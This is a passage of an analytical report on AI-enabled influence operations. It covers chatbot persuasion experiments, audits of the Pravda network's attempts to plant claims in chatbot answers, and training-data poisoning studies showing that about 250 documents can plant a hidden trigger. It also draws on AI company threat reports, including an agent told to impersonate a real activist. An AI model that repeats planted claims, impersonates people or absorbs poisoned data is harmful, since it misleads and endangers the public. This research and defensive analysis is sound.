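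An adversary who uses AI as a tool must first get strangers to talk to it. Suppose one target in twenty (an invented figure) agreed to a full conversation, and each conversation had the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found. The average shift across all targets would be about one point. An analyst who put the laboratory figure into a risk formula unadjusted would overstate the harm twentyfold.

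The effect shrinks further over time. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up 2,782 participants from the contest with human experts after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. This decay protects slow-forming attitudes better than it protects elections, because an adversary can time a campaign for the final week. Nobody has yet established whether repeated full conversations would sustain the effect.

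Real campaigns also have opponents, but each conversation in all of these experiments had only one persuader. The American results of Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect of competition. If the two chatbots reached equal numbers of the other side's voters, the shifts of 3.9 points towards Harris and 1.51 points towards Trump would mostly cancel out, leaving an average movement of about 1.2 points towards Harris. An adversary would therefore gain most from an audience that the other side is not reaching.

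The participants reported how they intended to vote, and researchers can't check how they actually voted because ballots are secret. Turnout is easier to study because US states keep public records of who voted, but none of these experiments measured it. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire targeted turnout.

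## Tests of AI systems: planting claims in what chatbots read and learn

In the persuasion experiments, researchers controlled the chatbot and told it which side to argue. An adversary who targets someone else's chatbot can only place text where the system may pick it up. To measure how often this works, testers ask chatbots about a false claim and count the answers that repeat it. Their results range from 5% to more than 50%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions, chatbots and scoring methods they used.

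### Where planted text gets in

An outsider's text can enter a chatbot's answer by four routes:

| Route | How it works | Time to take effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A developer collects text from the web and trains a model on it | Months, since the developer must train and release the model first | Until a newer model replaces it |
| Web retrieval | The chatbot searches the web and summarises what it finds | Hours or days, once a search engine has indexed the page | Until the page disappears, sinks in the rankings or lands on a blocklist |
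| Supplied document | A user or another program gives the model a file, an email or a web page | Immediate | Usually one conversation |
| Stored memory | The system saves a note from one conversation and reads it in later ones | The next conversation that uses the note | Until someone deletes the note |

Supplied documents and stored memory are suited to attacks on narrow targets. Some academics, for instance, have hidden instructions in their manuscripts to try to sway an AI reviewer. An adversary who wants to mislead the public has more to gain from training data and web retrieval, because one text can then affect the answers that thousands of people receive. Claims planted for retrieval take effect quickly but are easy to reverse, whereas claims planted in training data take effect slowly, and a developer cannot simply delete their influence from a finished model.

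Claims can also pass from one route to another. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so a claim from those websites could reach a model even if its developer had excluded the websites themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, lists the same network among the domains that its developers filtered out of their Russian-language data.

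### Two audits of the Pravda network

That network, called Pravda after the Russian word for "truth", is the best-known apparent attempt at LLM grooming. It started in April 2022 and had grown to about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries by early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* reports that one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The small readership is one reason analysts suspect that the sites are meant for machines. The network was still active in August 2026, when the Global Disinformation Index (2026) described an analysis of 1,799 articles that Pravda's Estonian branch had published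 in three months.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works on Russian disinformation from Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His claim is decent evidence of intent, but propagandists have reason to exaggerate their success to justify their budgets, so it is poor evidence that the effort worked.

Two groups tested the network's success within seven weeks of each other and reported very different figures. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) is an audit published for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) is an audit run from Manchester and Bern.

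| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each in an "innocent", a "leading" and a "malign" wording | 13: five adapted from the earlier audit, three on widely debunked claims, five on details found only on Pravda sites |
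| Answers | 450 | 416 (each question asked 32 times) |
| Answers repeating the falsehood | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits differ nearly sevenfold in how often chatbots repeated a falsehood but only about 1.5-fold in how often they linked to the Pravda network. The choice of questions can explain the difference in links. In the second audit, the three questions on widely debunked claims drew no Pravda links in 96 answers, the five borrowed questions drew 14 in 160 (9%), and the five on obscure details drew 20 in 160 (12.5%). The second audit's link rate could therefore have been anywhere from zero, if it had asked only about widely debunked claims, to about the first audit's 12%, if it had asked only about obscure details.

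The wording of a question matters as well as its subject. One question in the first audit was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was not available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). When the testers asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, another invented claim, four of the ten answered incorrectly.

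The difference in questions cannot explain all of the larger gap, though. Even if all 21 false answers in the second audit had come from the five borrowed questions, the rate on those questions would have been 21/160, or 13%, still far below 34%.

Alyukov and colleagues also object that the first audit came without a full list of questions or a coding scheme, and that its scoring grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The published breakdown does not obviously support the last objection. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the auditors put 48.2% of answers, including some that linked to the misleading source, in a separate category for correct debunking and called another 18.2% inconclusive.

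They leniently scored about ten answers as not supporting disinformation, even though these presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting them as failures would raise the rate from 5% to about 7.5%, so such leniency accounts for little of the difference.

The remaining possible explanations are the choice of chatbots and the date. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the second audit, so the average depends heavily on which chatbots are tested. The first audit included smaller services such as You.com and Mistral. AI companies also had almost seven weeks to react to bad publicity before the second audit. Neither paper makes it possible to separate these effects.

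The 5% is also less precise than an estimate from 416 independent answers would be, because the answers came from only 13 questions and four chatbots. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok gave a different verdict on only 3% to 4% of repeats, so asking each question 32 times added little information.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they can find nothing better, and that grooming explains little of this. They reason that successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only for narrow ones. They also point out that the network copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not other media have covered the subject, whereas an operation targeting data voids would concentrate on obscure stories.

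Sadeghi, who co-wrote the first audit, accepts much of this mechanism in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). When asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which the world's press covered heavily, every chatbot except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. Several failed when asked about Russian media reports that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in January 2025. Denmark's military has no such instructor. According to Sadeghi, propagandists fill gaps in coverage like this one on purpose. Blocking Pravda's sites would not solve the problem, because by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing them and were repeating the same stories from other Russian sources.

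Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, written for a company that sells disinformation monitoring, restates the one-in-three figure and says three independent investigations made it credible. But the other two investigations, by the French agency VIGINUM and the American Sunlight Project, documented the network's existence and size, which does not corroborate the failure rate. The objections about questions and scoring remain unanswered.

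The dispute is more about intent than mechanism, and intent may matter less to a forecaster. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because no reporter has written about something that never happened, and the void lasts until fact-checkers notice. Alyukov and colleagues find it reassuring that chatbots go wrong only when a user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered topic. That is reassuring for old claims about Ukrainian laboratories, but less so for a fabricated scandal in the last week of an election campaign, when many people may ask the same specific question at once.

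Neither audit shows that Pravda text has changed what any model learned in training. Links in an answer suggest that the chatbot found the pages through web search, and some of the stories in the first audit dated from February 2025, too recent for most of the tested models to have learned them in training. To test for an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off web search.

### Later audits

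*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that the institute attributes to the Russian state. Only two links led to the Pravda network, which republishes other outlets' material in bulk. Most of the other links to such sources led to state broadcasters such as RT and Sputnik or to sites connected with Russian intelligence. In this test, the chatbots cited the network far less often than the established outlets it copies.

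The rate of such citations was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those the institute calls malicious, in which a self-described journalist asked for material to support a fixed view. One request was for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street" for the army. A chatbot can cite RT without endorsing it, and the study did not score whether answers were true, so its 18% is not comparable with the 34% and the 5%.

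The most useful audit from 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, included a comparison with ordinary web search. Reporters and NewsGuard's researchers took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, all from about the previous eight months, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. In July they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the story, which required challenging the falsehood at the start, analysing the claim or its sources accurately and reaching the right conclusion. One answer from Meta AI failed because it attributed an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

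Search engines failed to challenge false stories more often than chatbots did, and the AI summaries above the search results failed most often. NPR counted a failure when a tool did not challenge a story in any way, which for a search engine meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Propagandists may therefore lose influence if people switch from search engines to chatbots, but they could gain influence from the AI summaries. The result is tentative because the test used only 30 questions, and Bing's summaries, which mostly failed, appeared for fewer than half of them.

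After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some answers. Repeating the test with the same questions would now give a better score, although a newly invented story might fool the systems as easily as before. In general, tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate protection against attackers who adapt.

NewsGuard's regular audits use fresh claims each time, which avoids this problem but makes it hard to compare results over time. NewsGuard reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than a third of the time in August 2025 and over 28% of the time in January 2026. The difference could reflect better chatbots or easier claims. The company sells fact-checking data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in high figures, although the NPR test also used its material and had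 a fairly favourable result.

Rankings of individual models also vary between tests. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions on Russian propaganda, and Anthropic's Claude models came top, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*. In a separate 2026 audit, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated 15% of pro-Kremlin falsehoods when prompted as a typical user would ask, citing Russian state-affiliated media every time. The results may differ because the Estonian test used a Claude model as its judge, which might favour other Claude models, though specialists in disinformation had validated it. They may also differ because a model that has learned accurate information about familiar propaganda can still be misled by what it retrieves about new propaganda.

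Language matters when it affects how much reliable text is available. Maristany de las Casas found similar citation rates in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have large independent presses. Sadeghi mentions tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. In Mandarin, where Chinese state media dominate, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time, compared with 24% in English.

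These rates apply only to people who ask about a planted story, and Google objected to the NPR test, arguing that such questions are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion questions a week and one in a million concerns a planted story (both numbers are invented). Of those 1,000 questions, the chatbot would answer 50 falsely at a failure rate of 5%, or 340 at 34%. If one question in ten thousand concerned a planted story, the totals would be 5,000 and 34,000. The disputed failure rates differ by a factor of about seven, while estimates of the share of relevant questions could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. AI companies could narrow that range by publishing aggregate figures on what people ask, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

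### Planting behaviour in training data

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so audits cannot establish whether planted text affected its training. Researchers have tested for such effects by training their own models on data they had corrupted.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents to the training data in which an unusual trigger phrase preceded random text. At every size, about 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt, while it behaved normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

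The same number of documents was enough to poison the smallest and largest models in this experiment, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much data. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

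Pravda published 14,400 times as many articles as that in 2024 alone, so it is tempting to conclude that it must already have succeeded. But the planted behaviour was gibberish after a trigger, and a political belief differs from it in several ways:

- The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. A claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a great deal of accurate reporting.
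- Gibberish is a single simple response. A belief has to show up in answers to many differently worded questions, in reply to users who have never heard of any trigger.
- The researchers controlled what went into the training data. A propagandist's articles must first get past a developer's filters, including those that remove duplicates, and Pravda's articles are copies.
- Commercial developers train their models further after this stage, and in some of the researchers' follow-up tests more training on clean data weakened the planted behaviour.

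The researchers left open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more complex behaviour. The experiment is strong evidence that an adversary could plant a hidden trigger with little effort. For planted claims, it is most relevant to names and events that hardly anyone else writes about, since an invented F-16 instructor, like an unusual trigger phrase, has little competing text in the training data.

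Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came closer to planting a belief, since their attack used false statements and no trigger. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with AI-written articles containing medical misinformation. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), or 0.001%, with falsehoods about vaccines. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost $5 to generate and increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the corruption.

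The 4.8% increase is a small shift in the answers, far from consistent support for the planted claim, and it came from small models that had no further safety training. If the same share of planted text, 0.001%, had the same effect in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, an adversary would need 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles of 500 tokens each. Pravda publishes twelve times that many articles a year, though they cover every subject that interests the Kremlin. Volume is therefore not the main obstacle, and filters and competing text probably matter more.

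There is some evidence that political slant can enter models through large amounts of text, though over decades and with a state's resources. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The researchers attribute it to government control of the media, which shapes most of the text available to learn from in a country's language. This evidence is observational, and no foreign adversary has comparable control over English-language text.

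Even deliberate training does not produce a predictable political slant. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models built on the same base but further trained for different language communities, asking them about ten contested wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Defenders can also make use of training data. According to NPR, the political scientist Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

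### Election conspiracy theories and fake images

Chatbots' clearest success in 2026 was in rejecting false claims that fact-checkers had been answering for years. Between February and August, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. The testers posed as believers, using material from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots rejected the claims, even under repeated pressure.

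Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected the chatbots to agree with users, as they tend to do. Instead, he says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), they praised the user's patriotism but presented the contrary evidence. The details were less reliable than the conclusions, and half of all answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many broken links led to pages that the federal government had taken down. A government can widen a data void by removing accurate pages, even if it publishes nothing false.

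The data-void explanation predicts this resistance to old claims, but the resistance is weaker evidence of how chatbots handle new ones. Norden argues that new election rumours mostly reuse old themes, such as ballots that appear after the polls close, so chatbots would have existing information to draw on. That is plausible for rumours about voting itself, but it protects individual candidates less. Chatbots did repeat the claim in a video about the Texas politician James Talarico.

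The same chatbots did badly with pictures, video and sound. The Brennan Center's testers used AI tools to make fake evidence, including an image of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. They then asked chatbots whether the items were authentic. Most answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had generated themselves, and some falsely linked the picture to a real event or a named photographer. NewsGuard tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. They failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts.

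A chatbot will therefore probably give a sound answer when a user asks whether fraud is widespread in postal voting, but it may say that a fake photograph of such fraud is real. An adversary who knows this has a reason to put the false claim in an image.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to attach a digital label to images that their tools generate. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots did not check for the labels when the Brennan Center retested them that autumn. Norden told Hendrix that the law also does not require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools.

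Specialised detectors have the opposite weakness. NewsGuard found that leading AI-image detection tools often declared authentic content fake. A politician could cite such a result to deny that a damaging photograph is genuine.

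## Threat reports from AI companies and platforms

Threat reports describe what adversaries do in practice, whereas experiments and audits measure what happens under conditions that researchers set up. The reports cover only adversaries that an AI company or a social media platform catches among its own users. They count campaigns and contain some evidence on reach, which is one of the steps towards success.

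### What each company can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's investigators may find an influence operation while the operator is still using its model, Claude, to choose targets and write material. Once the operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and relies on public sources and other companies' data to find out what happened.

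A social media platform, by contrast, can see which accounts post the material, whether they act together and who responds, but not the instructions that produced the text. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes detection based on behaviour and technical traces, which can work no matter how convincing the writing is. Neither AI companies nor platforms can see whether a reader changed their mind.

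The case of "Ervin B. Hoskins" shows how AI companies, platforms and publishers see different parts of the same operation. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer, was one of seven reporters invented by an Iranian operation. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that Instagram's data placed his account in Iran and that Meta removed it in August 2026. OpenAI could see the operators preparing articles and emails to editors, and it exposed the whole scheme in October. The publisher of a weekly newspaper in Florida saw only a finished column about the war with Iran. He printed it without checking who Hoskins was because it came from an organisation that had supplied the newspaper for years.

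Each AI company also sees only how its own products are used, and none sees what an adversary does with an open model run privately. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation that had made its videos with other companies' tools, but could not confirm which tools.

### Anthropic's nine operations

Anthropic disrupted these nine influence operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and rated most of them on Nimmo's six-category Breakout Scale:

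| Operator and audience | What the operator used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency, with audiences on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software for targeting voters and running fake accounts, and invented dossiers | Two |
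| Four accounts supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions, with audiences in Iran and abroad | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh, supporting the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist in private chats, profiling his contacts, writing posts | Two |
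| One person in Kenya, supporting the government | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, targeting the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports under a copied identity, and testimony meant for a UN session | Three |

LKM's network produced the most text. It published at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per fake news site, in about 20 languages and under the names of invented journalists. Every site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. The operator had Claude rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite ways for different audiences. Anthropic put the network in Category Two because most of the articles it examined drew little visible response from real people.

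That rating would not reflect chatbots retrieving the articles, which LKM had designed to raise the sites' search rankings. Anthropic did not report whether any chatbot retrieved them. Meta filters content from known influence operations out of its models' training data, but that would not have helped before the network was discovered.

In the Malaysian case, the operator used Claude mainly to build software for a commercial platform. The platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It controlled about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and it produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, but this did not stop the project. Anthropic found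 no evidence that the material had spread to real communities and again chose Category Two.

The Central African operation had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it in 2017. The media coordinator supplied topics and talking points that praised Russia and attacked France, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia and the country's president, scored their articles, and then recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it.

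The station had existed for years before its operators could use a model like Claude. AI did the work of writers and office staff, but the station reached its audience through the transmitter and brand it already had. Anthropic gives no audience figures, so the rating does not show how many people listened or what they thought of the broadcasts.

Anthropic's ratings are also not fully consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's criteria, the operation would be in Category Two, the rating LKM's network received on similar evidence. The Emirati operation's Category Three rating is also based on activity across several platforms. An analyst who uses these ratings in a model should allow for an error of about one category.

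The MEK-linked operation worked partly through private conversations, which the scale measures poorly. Its operators gave an AI agent roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it in Persian that it was now that person. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and recorded the arrest histories of people they hoped to reach. A conversation with someone they believe they know and trust might persuade people more than a stranger's post, and exposure could endanger those living under the Iranian government.

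### Influence sold as a service

Several of these operators were businesses. LKM supported different political sides, apparently depending on who paid, and Anthropic could not identify LKM's customers. BBS sold access to its Malaysian platform, marketed it as "military-grade", and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise retail brands. OpenAI considered the Iranian operation behind Hoskins consistent with a commercial campaign for hire, and in 2025 it linked a marketing firm to the Russian operation that used other companies' video tools. Meta reports the same trend across fraud, surveillance and influence, saying that adversaries "increasingly resemble markets rather than campaigns".

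This makes it harder for a forecaster to infer a sponsor's aims from a campaign's content. LKM's 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly favoured the Congolese government, and Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda. But these articles made up less than 4% of the total. A forecaster would probably fail to infer a single political goal from the rest, because the agency's own goal was revenue. A model of such an adversary would need to include prices and customers, and threat reports contain almost nothing about either.

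Commercial supply also makes it unclear what to count. Anthropic lists LKM's network as one operation, although it may have carried campaigns for several clients. Meta describes the opposite problem with Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian influence campaign on its platforms. After years of removals, the people behind it moved from a single high-volume operation to several smaller ones aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States, while continuing some of the original advertising in Europe. Meta's removals would therefore have increased the count of campaigns even if the total effort had stayed the same.

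### Invented experts and reporters

OpenAI's cases from 2026 involve less AI-written material than one might expect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. Operators who were very likely in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles on the institute's website. Investigators checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

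The institute's website listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, separately checked the list for the magazine *Fortune* and found that it included people who had died and an author who knew nothing about it. The institute disputes the accusations. Its promotional posts drew few views, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

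Banning the accounts removed the campaign's promotional posts but left the rest of the campaign in place. The Council on Foreign Relations noted afterwards that the website was still publishing and still listed UNICEF as a partner, although UNICEF had denied the partnership. Measuring the campaign by its AI-written output would have covered only its advertising.

The Iranian operation used AI more heavily and got its work into real publications. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven invented names in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked whether it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They then approved its revisions and asked for an email to the editor. Many of the arguments may have been legitimate criticism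 of American or Israeli policy, but Mina points out that readers were deceived about who was making them, which a fact-checker looking only at the claims would miss.

The real outlets had quite different levels of editorial control. One of the invented reporters posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior review. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 of the articles, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). That is about a fifth of the total, so the operation depended a good deal on one publication.

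The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles seem to have reached more people than the comments, but how many more is unknown, because an outlet's follower count doesn't measure how many people read a particular column.

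### Cheap text, scarce audiences

OpenAI similarly concluded that, among the campaigns its Iranian and Russian users had mentioned, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found that content reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it. LKM's network published about 90 articles for every one that the Iranian operation placed, but did not reach a comparable audience.

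Nimmo, who by then worked at OpenAI, expected this in May 2024, when the company released its first report on influence operations. He told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the text in front of people in a credible way. The evidence since then mostly supports him, but some of it comes from his own employer, and he created the scale that both companies use to grade operations.

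Threat reports cannot separate AI's effect on production from the effects of everything else an operator does. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren came closer to doing so in *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), by studying a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began to use generative AI. The site published more articles afterwards, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

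The study covers one site and has no comparison site, so other changes at the time may have contributed to the growth. The researchers also recruited the readers, as in other persuasion experiments, so the result doesn't show how often people would read the additional articles.

Whether higher output increases harm depends on how many additional readings the new articles attract. As an invented example, suppose a site publishes 100 articles a month, each is read 1,000 times, and 1% of readings change someone's mind, for a total of 1,000 changed minds. If AI triples the output to 300 articles but total readings stay at 100,000, the site still changes 1,000 minds. If each new article also gets 1,000 readings, the site changes 3,000. The French network looks more like the first case, and a campaign with reliable access to newspapers could come closer to the second.

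AI can also help an adversary get distribution, which complicates the pattern. Darren Linvill, one of the four researchers in the before-and-after study, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled much more a few years ago. An editor who accepts an article gives it an audience. In the MEK-linked operation, AI imitated someone who already had an audience. Making text easier to produce helps an operator most when convincing writing can win an audience, and least when the operator posts to accounts that nobody follows.

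Meta still considers platforms' defences a bottleneck for operations that use AI, although AI-generated content has become a near-standard part of them. In August 2026 it had not yet seen adversaries make extensive use of agents (AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks on their own), and it warned that defenders' advantage would probably not last indefinitely. Anthropic's cases from the following month include early examples of agent use. The Bangladeshi operation ran with little human oversight, and the MEK-linked agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Both save the operator labour, but neither shows that an agent can find an audience by itself.

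### Which operations reach a report

Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found and says they are not typical misuse. The nine influence operations it published are therefore a selection, and the total number is unknown. Their reach may not be typical either, so even if most of them stay in Categories One to Three, most influence operations may not.

An invented example shows how much selection can distort the apparent success rate of operations. Suppose ten of 100 operations reach a substantial audience. Investigators catch 60% of the 90 failures but only 20% of the ten successes, perhaps because the more skilful operators are also more careful. They have then caught 54 failures and two successes, a success rate of under 4%. If they publish both successes but only one in five failures, because failures are less interesting to read about, the published cases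 are two successes and about eleven failures, a success rate of about 15%. The true rate is 10%, but a reader of the reports could not tell whether the published rate was too high or too low.

The companies may miss important cases, since outsiders helped detect two of Anthropic's nine. Anthropic found the Central African operation, which it rated highest for reach, after a tip from the investigators who had studied the radio station. It found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned of an operator who had returned to its service following an earlier ban. With nine cases this could be chance, but an adversary that attracted no outside attention might have stayed hidden longer.

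Early bans create a different problem, because they change the outcome the company is trying to measure. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build a real audience, so the low rating may partly reflect the ban. But the ban cannot fully explain the rating. The network's sites were already publishing near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks in which it apparently attracted few readers.

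The companies also have an interest in how their findings look. Reporting an operation that was caught early and reached few people suggests that the product did limited harm and that the company polices it well. Reporting a formidable foreign adversary can help a company in debates about regulation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers operations, probably from China, about American data centres and tariffs that had no meaningful breakout. OpenAI has a large commercial stake in data centres. A related campaign, which OpenAI placed in Category One, spread false claims about the security of ChatGPT users' data, so OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself.

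The companies publish domain names, account names and screenshots that others can check, and journalists have confirmed parts of several reports. The existence of these operations is well supported, and so is much of the description of how the operations used AI. Judgements about their reach and who was ultimately responsible need more caution because they depend on evidence that the companies selected.

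Figures from the operators are even weaker evidence. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed numbers in the millions for a senior government official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million, so the platform itself could have produced a high count. BBS was also selling the service, which gave it a reason to show customers impressive numbers.

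Employees have similar incentives. OpenAI's October investigation also covered a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operation's organisers used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in some they took credit for events they had not caused. A risk model that treated such reports as evidence of success would overstate the operation's effect.

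One of their larger claims has some independent support. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. After a Polish outlet reported on it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. The press reports confirm the event and the politician's reaction, but the evidence that Russian operatives arranged the event comes largely from their own memos.

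## Case reports from elections: Slovakia, Romania and Texas

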